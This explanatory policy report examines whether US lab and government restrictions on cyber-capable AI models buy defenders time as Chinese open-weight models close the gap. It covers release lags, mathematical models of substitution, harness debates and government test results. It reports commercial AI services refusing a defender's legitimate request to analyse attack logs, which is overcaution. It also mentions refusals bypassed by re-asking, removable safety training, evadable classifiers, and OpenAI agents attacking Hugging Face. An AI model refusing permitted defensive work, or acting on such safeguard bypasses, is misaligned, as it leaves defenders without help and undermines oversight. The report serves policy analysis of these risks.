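# Can restrictions on US AI labs hold as Chinese models near parity on cyber tasks?

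## What is being restricted, and what is being compared

Since April 2026, American AI developers, and at times the US government, have limited who may use the AI models that are best at breaking into computer systems. These are general-purpose models, and their skill at attacking software comes largely from their skill at writing it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In that announcement, Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a short list of organizations. Over the following months, Chinese companies released models that came close to American ones on some cyber tests, and they published several of those models for anyone to download.

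A restriction on a US lab withholds a capability only until someone else supplies it, and after that it withholds only one company's product. Asking whether restrictions can hold therefore means asking both whether labs and officials will keep them in force and whether they keep a dangerous ability out of anyone's hands in the meantime. A rule could easily last for years but stop mattering after five months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. A state agency might steal the model, train its own on the outputs (a technique called distillation), buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. The volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software probably has none of these options. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026),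 the main disagreement in AI security is over how quickly China is catching up, and few dispute that it is.

### Closed and open weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file, and users send requests to the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, and closed models have performed best throughout, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

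A developer that keeps the file can watch for misuse, tighten the model's safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic shut off two models for all its customers in response to a government directive it received on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Open weights have no such switch. A developer can withhold its next version, but it cannot recall one it has already released. Copies sit on private machines, where no one can monitor their use, and their owners can pass them on. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but a person who holds the weights can often reverse that training with little effort. AISI found that the open models it tested put up little resistance even without this step. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

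The same openness is also useful, including for defense. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patient data stays there and no supplier can change or retire the model. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

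"Open" Chinese models are not always open at release. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. In between, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Anyone comparing models therefore has to state whether they are using the release date or the date the weights are published, after which the release cannot be reversed.

### Four cyber tasks

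"Cyber capability" covers at least four kinds of work.

The first is finding a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and many go unnoticed for years. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Finding a flaw shows that a particular line is wrong, but the flaw may be trivial or impossible to reach from outside.

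Using that knowledge in an attack requires an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Modern software has layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, describes how Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to break out of a web browser's protected area and gain higher privileges on the computer. Anthropic estimated that human experts would have needed weeks to do this.

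Carrying out an intrusion is a separate ability. The attacker has to get into a network, work out what is there, move from machine to machine and reach something worth stealing or breaking. This doesn't require a new flaw, since many networks are full of old flaws and badly configured machines. IAPS describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 against nine Mexican government organizations and compromised hundreds of internal servers in under two months. Testers measure this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted in them. One of AISI's ranges, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders, so success there is mainly evidence about weakly defended networks.

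To repair a flaw, somebody has to write a corrected version of the software (a patch), check that it breaks nothing, and install it on every affected machine. For FFmpeg, the maintainers have to write the fix, and then the many products that contain FFmpeg have to be updated. AI has helped less with repair so far. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged frontier models much better at speeding up the discovery of flaws than the development of patches. AI also can't decide for a hospital to take its systems offline for an update.

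Near parity means only that two models get comparable scores on a named task. Kimi K3 is the clearest example of why the task matters. In a joint test reported by The Decoder, it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once testers had given it a foothold, but it produced no full exploits on a set of 41 tasks where leading US models managed 20. The exploit result comes from ExploitBench, in which the model is given a known vulnerability and must produce a finished exploit, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart and part of NIST, the US standards agency.) The security company Irregular found a similar gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records useful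 vulnerability research by the model on Irregular's hardest problems, but no verified solution.

A model can be strong at one of these tasks and weak at another. An intrusion takes many steps but leaves room for failure, since a model that fails at one machine can try the next. The model mostly needs to keep track of a plan. An exploit against a modern browser leaves much less room for error, because code that nearly works gives the attacker nothing. Even within one task, a model's score depends partly on the setup around it. IAPS notes that smaller models from late 2024 completed some cyber ranges once researchers gave them suitable tools and software to coordinate the steps, and that raising the computing budget tenfold improved results on AISI's ranges by up to 59%.

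To judge restrictions, it is therefore useful to compare the other models available with what a particular attacker wants to do. Commey calls another model that is good enough for the capability in question an "adequate substitute". A criminal who wants to extort poorly protected small firms may find one in a model that cannot write new exploits. An intelligence service that wants to break into a well-defended target may have to wait considerably longer for one, or have its own people do the work.

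### Kinds of restriction

"Restriction" covers measures that affect labs in quite different ways. The mildest is gated access, where the developer releases a model only to approved users. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Policy writers call the general idea differential access. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out a range of approaches, from spreading lower-risk capabilities widely ("Promote Access") to tighter control as the risk rises. All of them aim to leave defenders better equipped than attackers.

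A developer can also restrict certain tasks rather than certain users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, are the same underlying model. Approved defenders got Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Everyone else got Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests and block them (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This lets the company sell the model's other abilities widely, but it also blocks a fair number of harmless requests and relies on classifiers that determined users may sometimes get past.

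A government order on who may use a model takes the choice away from the lab. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and because Anthropic couldn't check nationality on the spot, everyone lost access. A government request can have some of the same effect. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

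Pre-release testing lets officials examine a model before others receive it. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary version. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Licensing would go further by requiring developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. The order states that it authorizes no such requirement, for development or for release. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

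The last kind is a limit on training itself, such as a cap on computing power or an agreed pause. Project Glasswing, the June directive and the executive order contain no such limit.

Only a limit on training directly stops a lab from advancing. A lab under gated access or pre-release testing can keep training stronger models, as Anthropic did, releasing Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Orders on users mostly leave the same freedom. However, the June directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it affected the lab's research staff, and any order that cuts off customers also cuts off revenue that could pay for the next model. If Chinese labs kept going at their own pace, a limit on training would shrink the American lead, whereas a limit on release would leave the lead in place but hide part of it from the public. But Chinese labs may also slow down when American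 labs do, to the extent that their progress depends on access to American models they can copy.

### Three durations

Whether a restriction achieves anything depends on three lengths of time.

The first is how long the restriction lasts. The export controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days. Anthropic's limits on who can use its strongest cyber models have lasted much longer, although the company has loosened them, and in October it began letting qualifying security professionals apply for three tiers of access. It can be unclear when a restriction has ended. Anthropic said in April that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and by July the general public could use a newer model of the same class with the most dangerous functions blocked.

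The second is the release lag, the time between the release of a leading closed-weight model and the release of a Chinese or open-weight model that performs comparably on the same test. In July AISI put the lag for open-weight models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, with the low end for narrow technical problems and the high end for cyber ranges. It had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. American competitors can catch up much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks within weeks, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, but it was also a closed model, which OpenAI could monitor and withdraw. The lag can be measured only after a comparable model is released, so any figure for the newest closed model is a guess based on earlier ones. The lag also covers only released models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security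 at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that Chinese developers are keeping very good models private.

Defenders care about a slightly different quantity, the preparation window, which runs from when they gain a capability until attackers have an adequate substitute. Some Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public announcement, so their window opened before the release date. The window may not have opened at all for organizations outside the program.

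The third duration is how long repair takes. Writing a patch is often quicker than installing it. In a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, which IAPS cites, only 15% applied patches monthly or more often, and nearly half named fear of downtime as a main obstacle. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw. According to IAPS, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. These figures suggest that organizations that patch slowly have little time. They do not measure what the newest models have changed, because the average includes only exploited flaws and most of the fall came before Mythos Preview existed.

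Suppose a lab restricts access to a model for nine months, an adequate open-weight substitute appears after five, and the affected organizations need twelve to install their patches. For its last four months, the restriction gives no protection against attackers who have the substitute, and patching is still unfinished when it ends. Extending the restriction to a full year would not help, but faster patching or a longer lag before a substitute appears would.

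On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the same month. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the export controls followed on 12 June. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI published their joint test of it on 23 July. On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three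 new cyber ranges.

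## Models of when a restriction buys time

In practice, durations are uncertain and attackers differ, but the example of a nine-month restriction assumed otherwise. In July 2026 Commey published a mathematical model that treats the durations as random, gives different groups different waiting times, and calculates which groups a restriction slows down. The results show which quantities a restriction's effect depends on, but they cannot show whether any actual restriction works because the inputs are illustrative assumptions.

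### Who is waiting, and for what

In Commey's model, a lab has already built an AI model and must decide how to release it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, want the capability. So do distributed defenders, such as small utilities and the maintainers of open-source software, who have fewer ways to get it without the lab. Opportunistic attackers would misuse an AI model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble for one. Commey represents the harm they do as a steady yearly amount, which is low when the lab controls access and high when anyone can download the weights.

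In Commey's model, the lab has four options. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the AI model. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders early access for a period τ, then publishes the weights with safeguards. It can also publish safeguarded weights immediately, or publish weights with minimal restrictions. American labs' actions in 2026 only partly match these options. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access, but the public then got Fable 5, a closed AI model with some functions blocked. Commey's defender-first window instead ends with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

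Anyone the lab shuts out has to wait for an adequate substitute. Adversaries wait a random time T_S and defenders a random time T_D, with rates λ_S and λ_D. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. Commey assumes the waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of a substitute turning up in the coming week is the same however long the group has already waited.

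### When a restriction favors the attacker

A group that the lab shuts out has a substitute for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future, where the discount rate ρ gives the near future more weight. This fraction grows with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D, which Commey calls access inversion. In the paper's baseline case, adversaries find a substitute after about 13 months on average (λ_S = 0.95) and defenders after about 17 (λ_D = 0.70). With ρ at 0.35, adversaries have a substitute for 73% of the discounted future and defenders for 67%.

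The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how a restriction can slow a defender. The company's security team wanted AI help in sorting through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial AI services refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in the requests as offensive material. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on its own machines. OpenAI's attacking agents, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards as part of an internal test. Commey cautions that nobody measured how often such refusals happen, or whether GLM-5.2 did the work better than another AI model would have. Still, GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time and gave the defender an adequate substitute for the commercial services.

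A lab can't decide whether to release an AI model just from knowing that λ_S exceeds λ_D, partly because the two sides may get different amounts of use from the same model. The capability that an immediate release adds for a group by time t is q·e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5) but get five times as much use out of the model. After one year, release has added 0.68 units of expected capability for the adversaries and 0.61 for the defenders. Release therefore helps the adversaries more, even though under restriction they would also have been more likely than the defenders to have a substitute.

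Release also allows opportunistic misuse and creates copies that the lab can never withdraw, but it benefits everyone who uses the AI model for harmless work. Commey shows, for a simplified version of the model, that the case for broad release over controlled access steadily strengthens as λ_S rises, because control withholds less from the adversary. There may be a single threshold at which release becomes better than control, or there may be none. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control stays better however quickly adversaries find substitutes, and if the everyday benefits are large enough, release is better even when adversaries are slow.

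In the baseline case, adversaries find substitutes faster than excluded defenders do, but a defender-first window is still the best of the four policies because the selected defenders don't have to wait for a substitute. They get the AI model from the lab and deploy protection at a rate of 2.5 a year, more than twice the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Whether a restriction helps therefore depends heavily on who gets access and what they do with it.

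### The odds of a head start

A defender-first window gives a head start only if protection is in place before the adversary has a substitute and before the window closes. Let T_P be the time the selected defenders need to deploy protection, with rate μ. If T_P and T_S are independent, the probability of success is:

Pr(T_P < min(T_S, τ)) = μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would win the race with no time limit. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

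This example assumes a six-month window and an average substitute time of 4.5 months (λ_S ≈ 2.67 a year), roughly the gap between the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June and the announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. If defenders deploy at Commey's baseline rate of 2.5 a year, or 4.8 months on average, they succeed with a probability of about 0.45. If they deploy in one month on average (μ = 12), the probability is about 0.82. The middle row of the table uses a 63-day average repair time for the software sector, which is an input to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a separate model of release timing.

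| Average time to deploy protection | Random substitute time, six-month window | Random substitute time, unlimited window | Substitute after exactly 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 63 days (μ ≈ 5.8) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

In this example, even an unlimited window raises the slow defenders' chances only from 0.45 to 0.48, because one side or the other has usually finished by six months. Doubling their speed to 5 a year would raise the figure to 0.64. Commey gives a more extreme case with a one-year window, in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. The chance of a head start is then 0.11, and no extension can raise it above one in nine (about 0.111).

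In the last column, the substitute arrives after exactly 4.5 months instead of at a random time, and the first figure rises to about 0.61. The average wait is the same, but with exponential waiting times, one substitute in five arrives within the first month, before slow defenders have done much. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the attacker. A criminal group waiting for a free download depends on a Chinese lab's training schedule, and training takes months, so a roughly fixed delay seems reasonable. An intelligence service trying to steal the weights, or to buy access through a middleman, could succeed in the first week or never.

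The 4.5-month figure is the lag between releases. Commey warns that this lag differs from λ_S, the time an actor needs to get a working substitute, and lists λ_S among six inputs that nobody has measured. λ_S may be shorter than the release lag, because an attacker can steal an AI model or make do with a weaker one. It may also be longer, because many people who can download a model cannot easily run it themselves. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3.

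The formula treats "protection" as a single event, but a real organization fixes some flaws and leaves others. The 0.45 is perhaps easiest to read as the expected share of equally fast organizations that finish in time. The formula also assumes that T_P and T_S are independent, and Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out events that affect everyone at once. A Chinese open-weight release is such an event. It gives adversaries a substitute, and on the same day it gives one to the defenders whom the American lab turned away, if they can run it.

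Landolt and colleagues view early access more favorably, mainly because they assume that the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker. In their model, a lab chooses how long to reserve a new AI model for defenders, and then a defender and an attacker race over each vulnerability. A patch protects nobody until users install it, and a better AI model doesn't make them install it faster. When both sides get a better AI model, both work faster, but the attacker is ready earlier. As the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the modeled frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender is hardly better off.

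If defenders get Mythos Preview first, the frequency falls from 0.34 back to 0.27, and the lab's best window is about 168 days. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated draws for each of four successive AI models. The success rates behind these results are uncertain because Landolt and colleagues obtained them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the rates from benchmark results. The most important assumption here is that the attacker stays one generation behind until the lab opens access. The analysis includes no rival developer such as Moonshot and leaves competition between labs for later work. If an attacker takes 4.5 months on average to find a substitute, the chance of finding one before day 168 is about 71%.

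In both models, early access is worth having if defenders use it quickly, but the models differ on how long that benefit lasts. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue that attackers and defenders both work through. The outcome depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching, not just on patching speed. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching so much that finding flaws becomes the defenders' bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. A program like Glasswing helps with both discovery and repair, but only for the software its partners examine.

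### Which policy comes out best

Commey also compares the four policies on overall welfare, counting harm, misuse, everyday benefits, delay and irreversible losses. In the baseline case, the best defender-first window lasts 1.72 years and scores −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey advises against treating the window's length as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. The window's lead over safeguarded open weights is also small.

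The baseline values are assumptions, so varying them is more informative. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and recorded the best policy for each. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These percentages depend on the ranges used and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed the ranges, controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. When Commey widened them, controlled access won at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and minimally restricted weights won at 10.6%. An advocate of either controlled access or open release could therefore get a more favorable result by choosing the bounds. The defender-first window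 also won 118 of its 642 points by less than 0.01, when the typical margin was 0.227.

In this model, opportunistic misuse affects the ranking much more than the speed of adversaries' substitution does. As substitution speeds up from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, the share of points where controlled access wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. That is the effect of Chinese labs catching up, as far as the model can represent it. As opportunistic misuse increases from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. The model's best argument for keeping weights closed therefore has less to do with state agencies than with the many people who would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get. Safeguards on open weights can also deter some of these people, although a skilled user can remove the safeguards.

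How productively defenders use open weights matters about as much. As that productivity goes from low to high, the share of points for safeguarded open weights rises from 26.8% to 60.4%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related argument, without mathematics, that whether an open-weight model is an acceptable risk may depend on whether a society can absorb the harm.

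A lab's decision to keep or end a restriction is not good evidence of whether the restriction still buys time. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue whether or not it delays anyone dangerous, so a lab may have reason to keep a restriction that has stopped working. Landolt and colleagues see the opposite risk, that a lab may end a defender-first window earlier than would be best for everyone else because it loses sales during the delay.

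A state that already has an adequate substitute is a special case, and an important one if Chinese developers are keeping strong AI models private, as Stamos thinks possible. Restricting the American AI model then takes nothing away from that state, but it may still deprive defenders. Commey writes the advantage of safeguarded open release over controlled access as:

(Δb + Δh_D − Δm)/ρ − ΔI

Here Δb is the yearly gain in everyday benefits, Δh_D the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, Δm the added yearly harm from opportunistic misuse and ΔI the one-time loss from making the weights impossible to recall. The state's own capability does not appear because it is the same under release and control. Control can still be the better choice. At the paper's baseline values, release adds 0.26 a year in benefits and about 0.21 in misuse, and the one-time loss is equivalent to about 0.13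 a year. Release would come out ahead only if equipping defenders prevented at least 0.08 a year in harm.

The argument also requires the state's substitute to be as good as the American AI model for all the state's purposes. Kimi K3 could break into weakly defended networks but produced no full exploits in the joint government test. A state with an AI model like Kimi K3 would still gain something from the weights of Mythos Preview.

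### The software around the model

So far this section has treated the AI model as the thing that attackers lack. But a model also relies on software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools, keeps track of what it has done and checks its results. If most of the capability comes from the harness, an attacker with a good harness and an old open-weight model may already have an adequate substitute, and the true λ_S is higher than release dates suggest. Riegler and Strümke (2026), in *Position*, argue that security policy therefore targets the wrong thing when it restricts single AI models.

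Their main evidence is a small experiment. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a short program and used a very small open-weight model, running on a laptop, to look for them. With the full harness, which included hand-built components for spotting and confirming flaws, the system found all nine in about four minutes. The same model confirmed none when those components were switched off, although it pointed to the right line of code in two cases.

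The result shows that the harness found the flaws, but it does not show that a small AI model with a harness can replace Mythos Preview. Riegler and Strümke had improved their harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and conventional analysis tools found nearly everything. Another component had already made the one discovery credited to the AI model. They also never varied the size of the AI model, so they cannot tell whether a stronger one would have needed the harness. In the current version of their paper, they explicitly do not claim that systems matter more than models.

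Anthropic ran something close to the missing experiment (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser, and it produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the exercise. Anthropic was testing its own product, but such a large difference between two AI models is hard to attribute to the software around them. To find new vulnerabilities, the team used the same simple harness as in its earlier work, with a one-paragraph request to look for a flaw. Anthropic engineers without security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have one in the morning, so for people like them the model replaces expertise that a good harness would otherwise supply.

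The case for the harness is stronger when the task is finding flaws. Fort, who works at the security company AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the small models had been told which code to read and what kind of flaw to look for. This objection is serious because choosing where to look is a large part of the work.

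AISLE's *System Over Model* answered it with a system that scans a whole codebase without such directions. In repeated tests using very small AI models, the system detected one of Anthropic's showcase flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. It also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Riegler and Strümke cite a larger example, in which a project called AgentFlow used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to find ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. AgentFlow searched automatically for better harnesses and used 192 high-end processors for a week, which a state could afford but is well beyond a hobbyist's means.

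Studies of ordinary programming tasks disagree about how much a harness adds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two AI models in six of nine comparisons, and argues that the effect has persisted as AI models have improved. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), however, the advantage of a fuller harness shrank from about 6 percentage points with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max, though DeepSeek's models did not follow this pattern. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found no harness that led consistently across seven AI models. On long programming jobs, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried three alternative harnesses with four AI models, and none raised any model's pass rate. Cyber tasks may reward specialist harnesses more than programming does, but these results give little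 reason to think that an attacker can reliably make up for a weaker AI model with better software around it.

Riegler and Strümke have partly changed their view. In an early version of their paper, they argued that withholding any single AI model gives defenders no extra time. In the current version, they grant that restrictions "do buy time" on particular exploits against particular products, and call them necessary but not sufficient. They still maintain that the general class of capability has already spread, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, which makes it weaker evidence of spread than it seems.

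They also accept that typical attackers lack the skill to build a good harness, but they consider this largely irrelevant to policy. They argue that restrictions are aimed at states and organized crime, which have that skill, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. The point about published harnesses is convincing, but the point about targets leaves out opportunists, who do the most to make controlled access worthwhile in Commey's calculations.

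The argument about harnesses also supports restriction in one respect, as Riegler and Strümke acknowledge. A developer's tests of its own model give a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone else may later build a better harness for it. Limiting access is a reasonable precaution. The developer of a closed model can still respond to a new harness. If the weights are public, the new harness works with every downloaded copy, so a Chinese model that didn't meet an attacker's needs at release could become an adequate substitute months later without any new release.

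## Government tests of Chinese models on cyber tasks

AISI measures the release lag, which in 2026 was usually between four and seven months. The Chinese models were further behind at writing exploits for a modern browser and breaking into a well-secured network, and had not caught up on those tasks when the two governments last tested them. Nobody has measured how long attackers wait for an adequate substitute.

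### The level set in the spring

AISI runs two kinds of cyber test, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Each challenge tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the challenges by who could solve them, from a technical person who knows little about security to an expert with ten years' experience. Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills over a long attack.

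AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the results that Chinese labs then had to match. Mythos Preview solved expert challenges 73% of the time, whereas no model could solve any of them a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The 32 steps are checkpoints along a mostly fixed route. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the attacker first surveys the network and exploits a website, then steals passwords and moves from machine to machine. Later it tampers with the system the simulated company uses to build its software, and finally it steals data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has done much less than half the work.

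Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The testers stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a second range that includes industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test didn't measure its ability to attack the industrial part.

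*OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, finishing "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and doing better than Mythos Preview on some capture-the-flag tasks. Both models were well above the trend AISI estimated in February.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A Chinese model that matched the April scores would still have trailed the best version of Mythos Preview in May.

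### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's first published measurement of the lag, in July, covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks so it could compare the results with those of older models. Most of the 70 are fairly easy. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and only 8 are at expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

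GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. AISI found this at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's figure of 6 to 10 months for 2025 came from unpublished tests of open models released between January and September of that year.

These figures are approximate because they depend on which older model counts as the match. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, put the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months, but it placed V4-Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A match with GPT-5 would mean V4-Pro was about eight months behind. The token limit does not seem to explain the result, since AISI found the same closed models to be the nearest matches when it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per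 task.

The Chinese models did worse on the long task, "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when new. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges.

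AISI also could not tell why a model stalls. It may lack a skill that the next step requires, or it may lose track of a long plan. The difference matters to an attacker because a good harness can keep track of the plan, and a moderately skilled person can direct the model back to it. A missing skill is harder to supply unless the attacker already has it.

The Chinese models were cheaper to run. The table gives AISI's estimates at the developers' advertised prices. For short tasks, each pair of figures covers only the tasks that both models solved every time.

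| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range attempt, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds, but much less when it keeps getting stuck at the same place, as V4-Pro seems to have done on the range. AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so its costs may have differed from these.

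AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that no one could predict from the result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models from February, before that jump.

### Kimi K3

In November 2025, eight months before the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on two public benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly cataloged vulnerabilities, the model scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. DeepSeek's older V3.1 also scored 40.0% on Cybench, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but on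 cyber tasks it was only a modest improvement over V3.1.

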